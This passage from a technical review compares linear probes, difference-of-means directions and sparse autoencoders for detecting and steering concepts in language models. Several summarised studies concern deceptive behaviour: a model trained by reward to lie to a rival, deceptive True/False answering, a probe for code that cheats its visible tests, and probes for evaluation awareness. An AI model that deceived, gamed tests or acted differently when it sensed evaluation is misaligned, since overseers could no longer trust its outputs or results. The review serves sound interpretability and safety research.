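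Their other network was a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and the probes estimated these probabilities. An exact formula gives the correct prediction for any set of probabilities, so Emneby and colleagues could steer the activations towards a chosen set of probabilities and check the output against the formula.

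| Network | Fit | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
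| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

On Llama, copying along the least-squares direction gave the same loss as no intervention. The ridge and DAS directions roughly halved the loss, but the model's answer was still typically off by about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. On the small transformer, the ridge probe steered nearly as accurately as DAS, while the least-squares probe had almost no effect.

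When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts for Llama, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. With 6,400 training prompts and 4,096 weights, overfitting alone would produce about as large a gap as the least-squares probe showed. The standard formulas for least squares also imply that a probe fitted to unlimited prompts would have a loss of roughly 0.14, half the ridge probe's. The ridge penalty that worked best for interventions therefore seems to discard readable information about birth years. The experiment doesn't show whether the least-squares direction from unlimited prompts would still fail to change the output.

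On the small transformer, the least-squares probe had a lower held-out loss than the ridge probe (0.0004 compared with 0.005), but changing activations along its direction still didn't affect the output. Sampling noise can't be the cause in the main experiment, because the dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small could be rounding error, but Emneby and colleagues don't settle on a source.

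Components that have no effect individually might have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on Llama within the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. DAS found no direction in that span that changed the output.

These interventions move the activation only slightly along a direction in which activations vary little. On Llama, the standard deviation is 0.14 along the least-squares direction and 2.0 along the ridge direction. The results show that ordinary variation along the least-squares direction has almost no influence on the answer. A much larger change might influence it, as happens along a dormant direction.

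On Llama, the ridge probe puts little weight on the first principal component, even though that component's variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the probe. A very large ridge penalty makes the weight on each component proportional to that component's covariance with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets little weight.

The positive result for ridge regression depends on how Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty. They used only the labels to fit probes with about a dozen penalties, then kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. It is informative that a probe fitted this way came within 30° of the DAS direction in each network. But most analysts would choose the penalty by held-out accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how well that would work. The evidence is also limited to two networks and continuous targets.

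### The same penalty with two classes

Least squares on two-valued labels gives Fisher's direction, so the same mechanism should affect classifiers. With these labels, each component's covariance with the label is proportional to the difference between the class averages along that component, and chance differences on low-variance components get large weights. Emneby and colleagues didn't test this.

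*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of penalties on two-class labels. It used the penalised version of Fisher's rule, $w \propto (\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1}\delta$, which approaches the direction of the difference of means, $\delta$, as $\gamma$ grows. Ridge regression on the labels gives the same directions, because the between-class term $S_Bw$ still points along $\delta$ when we add a penalty. The experiments had fewer examples than entries per activation, so at very small penalties the training examples in each class project to nearly the same value.

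The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The steering strength was set for each direction so that all of them changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, and no direction could appear more effective merely by disturbing the model more. The table gives the steering effect relative to the difference of means, with penalties in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry.

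| Concept | Model | $\gamma = \tau$ | $\gamma = 10\tau$ | $\gamma = 100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Classification was best near $\gamma = \tau$, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a larger penalty in all six cases. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 cases.

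A simple model, in which only the part of the push along the difference of means affects the behaviour, predicts most of the steering curve. The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The most lightly penalised directions in the table have cosine similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so in this model most of the push has no effect. These directions also disturb neutral predictions less, which allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but that isn't enough to compensate for the low similarity.

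The size of the advantage is less reliable. In the sentiment experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while steering acted on its first 24 words followed by a fixed phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short text for both, the direction at $\gamma = \tau$ steered only 22–54% as strongly as the difference of means, and the advantage of intermediate penalties disappeared in Llama and Gemma. A similar change to the truthfulness prompts had the opposite effect in Gemma. The difference of means lost two thirds of its effect, and the direction at $\gamma = \tau$ then steered 1.3 times as strongly as it did.

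In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from the system (the developer) and the user. A nearly unpenalised Fisher direction predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 92% for logistic regression and 81% for the difference of means. But steering along the Fisher direction raised the share of coherent answers that obeyed the system only from 13.2% to 15.6%.

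Steering along the average of four logistic directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict, raised this share to 53.0%. When all directions were applied at the same, slightly lower strength, the separate ones reached 11% to 26%, while their average reached 39.5%. Averaging may have cancelled parts of each direction that were specific to one kind of conflict or due to chance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't steer along the difference of means, and they tested only one model and four kinds of conflict.

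### Failures of the difference of means

A small independent test in 2026 compared the difference of means with logistic regression on two behaviours, refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The experimenter deleted each method's direction from the activations and checked whether the behaviour became less frequent.

| Model and behaviour | Deleting the difference of means | Deleting the logistic direction |
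|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Failed, with 3 points more refusal | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four training checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is a confound that varies a lot within each class, such as how formal the prompts are. If formal prompts are somewhat more common in one class, the difference of means combines a part that the model uses with a large part due to formality, so deleting it removes mostly formality. On Gemma-2, the experimenter removed the direction of greatest within-class variance and then recomputed the difference of means. Deleting the new direction reduced refusal by 17 points.

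This supports the explanation for Gemma-2, but the same correction slightly weakened the effect on refusal in Llama-3. The experimenter also proposed a rule for when to apply the correction, but chose its threshold using the same models and behaviours, so the rule needs to be tested on other models and behaviours.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering by adding it had the opposite of the intended effect, making the model refuse less and invent more answers.

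The label recorded whether the entity was real, whereas the behaviour was whether the model admitted ignorance. The guarantee EleutherAI proved for the difference of means applies to a linear reader that predicts the chosen label, and a model that invents a capital for Norlandia may not be using such a reader. A direction built from the output weights for words typical of refusals was more effective. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between the detecting and steering directions did not predict which behaviours could be steered.

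*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. A probe can predict whether these models will answer correctly. The paper tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and the difference of means, but none consistently improved the answers. The evaluations were small, but the result is plausible because a model can contain a signal that its answer will be wrong without containing the information needed to answer correctly.

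### Possible explanations for the mixed results

Differences in variance can explain failures at both ends of the penalty scale. Suppose a network's activation has three uncorrelated features, and its output is simply the first:

- The first has variance 1 within each class, and its class averages are 1 apart.
- The second is a loud confound, with variance 100 and averages 5 apart.
- The third is quiet, with variance 0.0001 and equal averages, but in a sample of 100 items per class the averages typically differ by 0.0014 by chance.

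If the other estimates are exact, the penalised version of Fisher's rule gives the following results for equally common Gaussian classes.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Weights, up to scale | Error on new items | Change in output from a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.05, 14.1) | 29.0% | 0.07 |
| 1 | (1, 0.10, 0.003) | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Unlimited (difference of means) | (1, 5, 0.001) | 39.7% | 0.20 |

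The unpenalised direction classifies best but points mostly along the quiet feature, like Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probes. The difference of means points mostly along the confound, as it may have done for refusal in Gemma-2. A moderate penalty avoids both problems in this example. But if the network's output were the second feature, the difference of means would be the best of the three for steering. The labels and activations would be the same in either case, so an analyst can't use them to choose the penalty.

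Regularisation also affects comparisons with logistic regression. With balanced classes and a strong penalty on the squared weights, the logistic regression probe points nearly along the difference of means, as the penalised Fisher direction does. If there is no penalty and the training data are perfectly separable, the probe approaches the direction with the widest margin. Two experiments using logistic regression may therefore test quite different directions.

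*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means. For compassion, their average cosine similarities were 0.98 and 0.99 in the two models tested. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment, the similarity was 0.07. Steering along two directions with a similarity of 0.99 has nearly the same effect, while directions with a similarity of 0.07 can have very different effects.

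Variance in the activations is only part of the explanation, because the later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated how a small step $v$ changes the probability of words that express a concept. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the words' scores, and let $r$ be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The change in probability is approximately

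$$\sigma(Jv)\;\sigma(r)\;\mathrm{corr}(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is small if the later layers barely respond to the step. The second is small if the concept's words are very improbable in the current context, and the third is negative if the step favours other words.

Across four language models and 50 concepts, the first factor was 26.4% larger for the difference of means than for linear probes. Shafran and Geva then restricted the probes to the 128 directions that the later layers were most sensitive to. This raised a combined score for concept expression and fluency by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often performed about as well as the difference of means, which suggests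 that ordinary probes steer badly partly because they use directions that have little effect on the later layers.

The most effective direction for a concept also changed with the context. Shafran and Geva calculated it separately in different texts, and in most models the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was below 0.2. A fixed direction can therefore promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another.

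## Supervised directions compared with features found without labels

Every direction in these experiments depends on a label that somebody chose. If the formality of the prompts confounds a refusal probe, as it may have done in Gemma-2, researchers can't tell from the fitted weights, because nobody labelled formality. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels, on a large collection of activations, and then look through its features for concepts they recognise.

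### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the equations for a common version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

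TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns form the dictionary. An entry of $z$, usually called a feature, is the amount of one dictionary direction in the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. With no limit on $z$ this would be too easy, because a dictionary that contains every coordinate axis, in both directions, can rebuild any activation. TopK imposes a limit directly. The older alternative adds a penalty on the size of the entries:

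$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Suppose many activations are multiples of (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly, but with a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. A dictionary that includes (0.6, 0.8) needs only one entry and has a penalty of $\lambda$, so training favours the second dictionary. Sparsity therefore gives a reason to prefer one set of axes within a subspace, which the Bayes error did not. However, sparsity favours short descriptions, and users have to hope that the shortest ones correspond to concepts.

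The penalty also shrinks the amounts. If an activation contains an amount $a$ of a single direction, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so each amount is reduced by $\lambda/2$, and amounts below $\lambda/2$ are set to zero. TopK avoids this but allows the same number of features for a simple input as for a complicated one. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves amounts above it unchanged.

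None of these rules guarantees that the dictionary contains the directions that generated the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an artificial test with 128 known directions. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$. A trained dictionary may also split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may replace a broader one on some inputs. A feature for European cities might stay at zero for Paris if Paris has its own feature. A zero is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the concept.

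### Finding concepts nobody labelled

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Because there are thousands of features, researchers usually use a language model to work out what each one responds to. The model compares texts on which the feature is high with texts on which it is low, and proposes a description. A language model can then label new texts for the described concept to test whether the description predicts the feature's values.

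Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept. They cite a study by Movva and others of which concepts make people click on news headlines. To use a probe, a researcher would first have to guess a concept, such as surprise, and label headlines for it. Movva's group instead trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly.

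In another example, a language model completed the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Using a method closely related to an SAE, Lindsey and others found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance, and interventions supported this interpretation. Few people would have thought to fit a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

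An unreliable feature does less harm here than in a detector, because once the concept has a name, a researcher can label fresh data for it, test the hypothesis, and fit an ordinary discriminant if they want a detector. The descriptions need such tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks, much as probes can do well on untrained networks.

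### Detecting a concept that is already known

If the concept is known, one reason to fit a direction to labels is that the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), like a projection, can't lower the Bayes error and will raise it if it discards something relevant. Another is that the SAE's dictionary may have no single feature for the concept. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, a 2026 study of a physics model, a linear probe predicted errors in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no individual SAE feature passed the validation tests for that target. The comparison favors the probe, which could combine all 256 entries of the activation.

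The two approaches sometimes agree. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) reports that SAEs trained without class labels contain features aligned with the activations of class names, such as the word "France".

The argument from the Bayes error also depends on having enough data to fit a good classifier. With 50 labelled examples, choosing among a few well-defined features might work better than fitting thousands of weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments used activations from Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features whose averages differed most between the classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were logistic regression on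 the activations and four other kinds of classifier.

Kantamneni's group picked a method for each task by its validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. This avoided the bias toward SAEs that would come from trying many probes and reporting the best test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes brought no average gain when the group reduced the training set to as few as two examples, or when it separately varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%. They also did not beat logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong.

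They also did worse overall on eight tasks where the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase. Its English-only behaviour would have been hard to guess from its description, "mentions of living rooms".

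Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier study had found SAE probes slightly ahead. When their SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all the words of a text, and the baselines used only the last word, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Giving the baselines a learned weighting of the words cut that share to 8.7%. There were only 60 datasets, so a handful of them account for the change. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the way words are combined can't explain every disagreement in the literature, since another study that favoured SAEs also examined how to combine them.

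SAE features did help to find faults in the data. One responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labels as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. But ordinary logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences. The feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples, but it must have been less accurate on the rest, because their overall accuracy on the corrected labels was about equal.

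### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAEs' own features. A language model wrote most of the 144 training texts for each concept. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The answer's score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one rating is low.

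| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
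| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE did worse at detection mostly because of its feature descriptions. Using the training labels to pick the feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually did contain a suitable direction, but with a different description. Picking features this way means the detection is no longer label-free. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the concepts were also fairly easy to recognise from vocabulary.

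The methods rank quite differently on steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered less well than the SAE feature. The feature selected using labels was a far better detector than the one chosen by description, but slightly worse at steering. The difference of means beat the SAE on both tasks, though it was much worse than prompting at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor descriptions had also lowered the SAEs' steering scores. They matched SAE features to the topic tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the best-matched features gave scores close to those of LoRA in the earlier benchmark, though still below prompting.

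This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but weaker evidence about how SAEs compare with other methods, because Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags that had a well-matched feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, so those concepts were probably easier. The dictionary may have no good feature for the particular concept someone needs to steer towards.

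*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested whether steering could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, for 32 languages. Its score combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance to the question. The difference of means scored 84.5, prompting 67.7, linear probes 48.6, SAEs 42.3, Fisher's direction 23.6 and principal components 15.1. The probes were more than 99% accurate from layer 14 onwards, so poor detection can't explain their low steering score. They scored higher than the SAEs, the reverse of the result on the previous benchmark.

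The difference of means is a supervised method because it requires a language label for every text, though the paper groups it with unsupervised methods and suggests that supervised ones overfit. It also used 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, against 100,000 for Fisher's direction. SAEs were available at only five layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the best SAE result came from a different layer than the best difference-of-means result. The SAE's dictionary therefore can't explain the whole 42-point gap. The gap also varied a lot by language, with the SAE scoring 85.4 for Chinese and 10.0 for Japanese.

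Fisher's direction did better in another experiment on language control. In *LangFIR* (2026), its accuracy was 8.5% on Gemma 3 1B, 43.0% on Gemma 3 4B and 62.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. Principal components stayed below 10% on all three. Prompting reached 82% to 95%, ahead of every steering method tested. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of *CLaS-Bench*, but they are a reason not to judge Fisher's direction in general by the 23.6 alone.

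### Splitting a truth probe into features

An SAE can also break a supervised direction into features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to test whether the features most aligned with the probe were the ones that affected the model's answers. They showed the model factual statements, for example about cities and inventors, and instructed it to respond deceptively with "True" or "False".

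The probe used an earlier method by Bürger and others. This method regresses the activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation, and keeps the part due to truth. Predicting activations from labels gives a pattern, close to the difference of means, whereas logistic regression would give a filter. At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

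Tiwari's group left logistic regression out of the main analysis because its most heavily weighted features depended on the strength of the penalty. Under the strongest penalty, only about 4 of the top 30 features were the same as with no penalty, although training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

The SAE had 16,384 features. Let $d_i$ be the dictionary direction of feature $i$, $w$ the probe direction, and $m$ the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two rankings used

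$$|w^\top d_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|\nabla m \cdot d_i\right|$$

The first is the feature's alignment with the probe. The second is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature, averaged over statements. Both compare the same dictionary directions with a vector, using the probe direction for the first and the output's gradient for the second.

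Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive, though that is still about 20 times the overlap expected by chance. Over the whole dictionary, the rank correlation between alignment and sensitivity was 0.10.

To test the features, the experimenters subtracted $z_i d_i$ from the activation for every feature in a group and let the model finish its answer. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so any change in the answer comes only from removing the chosen features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers between "True" and "False", and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

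With rankings computed on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The probe-only features had clearly less effect than the shared ones but far more than random ones, so calling them mere readouts would be too strong.

In one run of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710. Of those answers, 86 (12%) changed to "False", while 4 of the "False" answers (4%) changed to "True". Tiwari and colleagues treat the difference between 86 and 4 as a sign that the shared features carry evidence for "True". However, far more answers could change from "True" to "False" than the other way, and the percentages are much less lopsided than the counts.

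Alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a typical activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds 0.5. A small set of features was therefore also selected so that their contributions $z_i\,w^\top d_i$ would together reproduce the probe's score. The table compares groups of 16 features, with results averaged over five runs.

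| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Selecting features by both alignment and activation had nearly three times the effect of selecting by alignment alone. It also beat both selections that used information about the model's output, although it used none itself. So the probe was a reasonable guide to which features mattered, provided that one also considered how strongly each feature was active.

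It is less clear why features high on both rankings did better than those high on either one alone. The paper's explanation is that the overlap keeps features that are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the opposite way.

Deleting the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had not just found information the model ignores. The experiment is therefore about how to interpret the parts of a direction that affects the output. It covers one main probe, at one layer of one model, under deceptive instructions. Another SAE could divide the same direction differently.

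The SAE's reconstructions were also imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations. This error matters more when the missing part contains the probe's signal. A second experiment used a probe on Qwen3-8B for code that cheats its visible tests. The reconstructions preserved only 26% of the probe's margin between cheating and correct code. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the originals. Most of the signal this probe used was missing from the SAE's features, so no ranking of those features could have explained it.

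## Classes that separate on a correlated feature

A probe can pass held-out and shuffled-label tests and still rely on a feature that merely accompanies the label in every example. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested whether Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (applying a rule), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They took 250 questions for each kind from a different dataset: logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction, and pairs of competing hypotheses from αNLI for abduction.

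At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe separated the three kinds with 100% cross-validated accuracy, and none of 5,000 shuffles of the labels gave accuracy that high. But the datasets also differ in vocabulary, topic, layout and number of answer options (two for αNLI, four for the others), so a probe that recognised only the dataset would also score 100%.

### Removing the dataset also removes the label

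Sahoo's group then tried to remove the differences in format. They used ridge regression to predict each activation from its source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe fitted to what was left was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

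That doesn't follow, because each source dataset corresponds to exactly one kind of reasoning. A regression on the source predicts the average activation of each dataset. Subtracting that prediction leaves all three classes with the same average, apart from a small remainder due to the ridge penalty. This is linear erasure of the label, so accuracy had to fall to about chance whether the original probe relied on format, reasoning or both. Subtracting each species' average from Fisher's iris data would have the same effect, even though the three species differ in petal length.

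Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and response length. That wouldn't settle the question either. Only the abductive questions have two options, so regressing out option count also removes the average difference between abduction and the other two kinds, whatever its cause. Response length may also depend on how the model reasons.

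Option count can't be the whole explanation, because a probe still separated deduction from induction almost perfectly with only the two four-option datasets. The reported 33.3% accuracy for predicting the kind of reasoning from option count alone looks like a mistake. A classifier given only the number of options could get every abductive question right and half of the others, or 66.7% overall.

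Their other two tests are weak evidence that the model reasons in the same way throughout. In the steering test, they added the difference between two classes' average activations while the model retried questions it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). But the test used at most 15 questions, so the gap is about one question, and the test could have detected only a large effect.

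They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The reasoning matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time, about nine points above chance. They call this difference marginal, but with several hundred answers it is unlikely to be an accident.

The study shows that the 100% accuracy cannot be attributed to reasoning, but how much of it comes from format is still unknown.

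### Crossed and matched designs

To answer it, an experimenter would need a crossed design, with all three kinds of reasoning in every format and from every source. In a matched design, the examples come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest.

A simple model shows what crossing achieves. Suppose that a property $e$ and a format $f$ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that the activation is

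$$x = e\,u + f\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the directions along which the property and the format move it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $e$ and $f$ in the dataset, the difference of means for the property is

$$\delta = 2(u + \rho\, v)$$

When each value of the property has its own format, $\rho = 1$ and the difference of means mixes the two directions. More data of the same kind will not separate them. When all four combinations are equally common, $\rho = 0$ and only $u$ is left.

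The table gives Fisher's direction for $u = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 3)$ and independent noise with variance 1.

| Training examples with $e = f$ | Fisher's direction | Error on items with $e = f$ | Error on items with $e \neq f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 3) | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 95% | (1, 1.0) | 0.2% | 92.1% |
| 50% (crossed) | (1, 0) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

On held-out data with the same confound, the probe in the first row looks far better than the one in the last. The first probe's reliance on the correlated feature shows up only on items that break the correlation. Making such items 5% of the training data barely helps.

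*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can make a model seem to have hidden the truth. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding this behaviour until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted on conversations with the ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

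With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With a rival, they are opposites, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu fitted probes on both kinds of conversation, their AUROC for the truth was 1.000. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may be detecting a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. Even so, the result shows that the truth had not disappeared from the activations.

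In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation was the better truth probe, but the ally-fitted direction had a larger effect when used for steering. When the bit was 1, adding the direction fitted on both moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while adding the ally-fitted direction moved it between 16% and 93%. This doesn't show that the model uses either direction to represent the truth, because adding a fixed vector may simply favour one answer.

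### Probes for evaluation awareness

Researchers have run crossed experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They usually build probes for it by comparing benchmark questions with user messages, which also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) added the two missing combinations. For ordinary use in a benchmark format, a language model rewrote user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For evaluation in a casual format, the paper used opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

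| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly responds to the benchmark format rather than to formal language. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on it.

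The second row is weaker evidence that a probe can find evaluation awareness. Every example of ordinary use comes from ShareGPT and no example of evaluation does, so the source still determines the label, as it did for the three kinds of reasoning. The MuTual lines are also only the first lines of conversations, without the test questions that follow, and Devbunova describes them as an approximation. A probe that classifies all of them as evaluation has probably learned to recognise MuTual. Testing it on prompts from sources that weren't in the training data would show whether it has learned anything more general.

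A matched design removes differences in source by keeping the task the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. The wording can still be a confound, because the probe can separate the prompts by the words used rather than by what they suggest.

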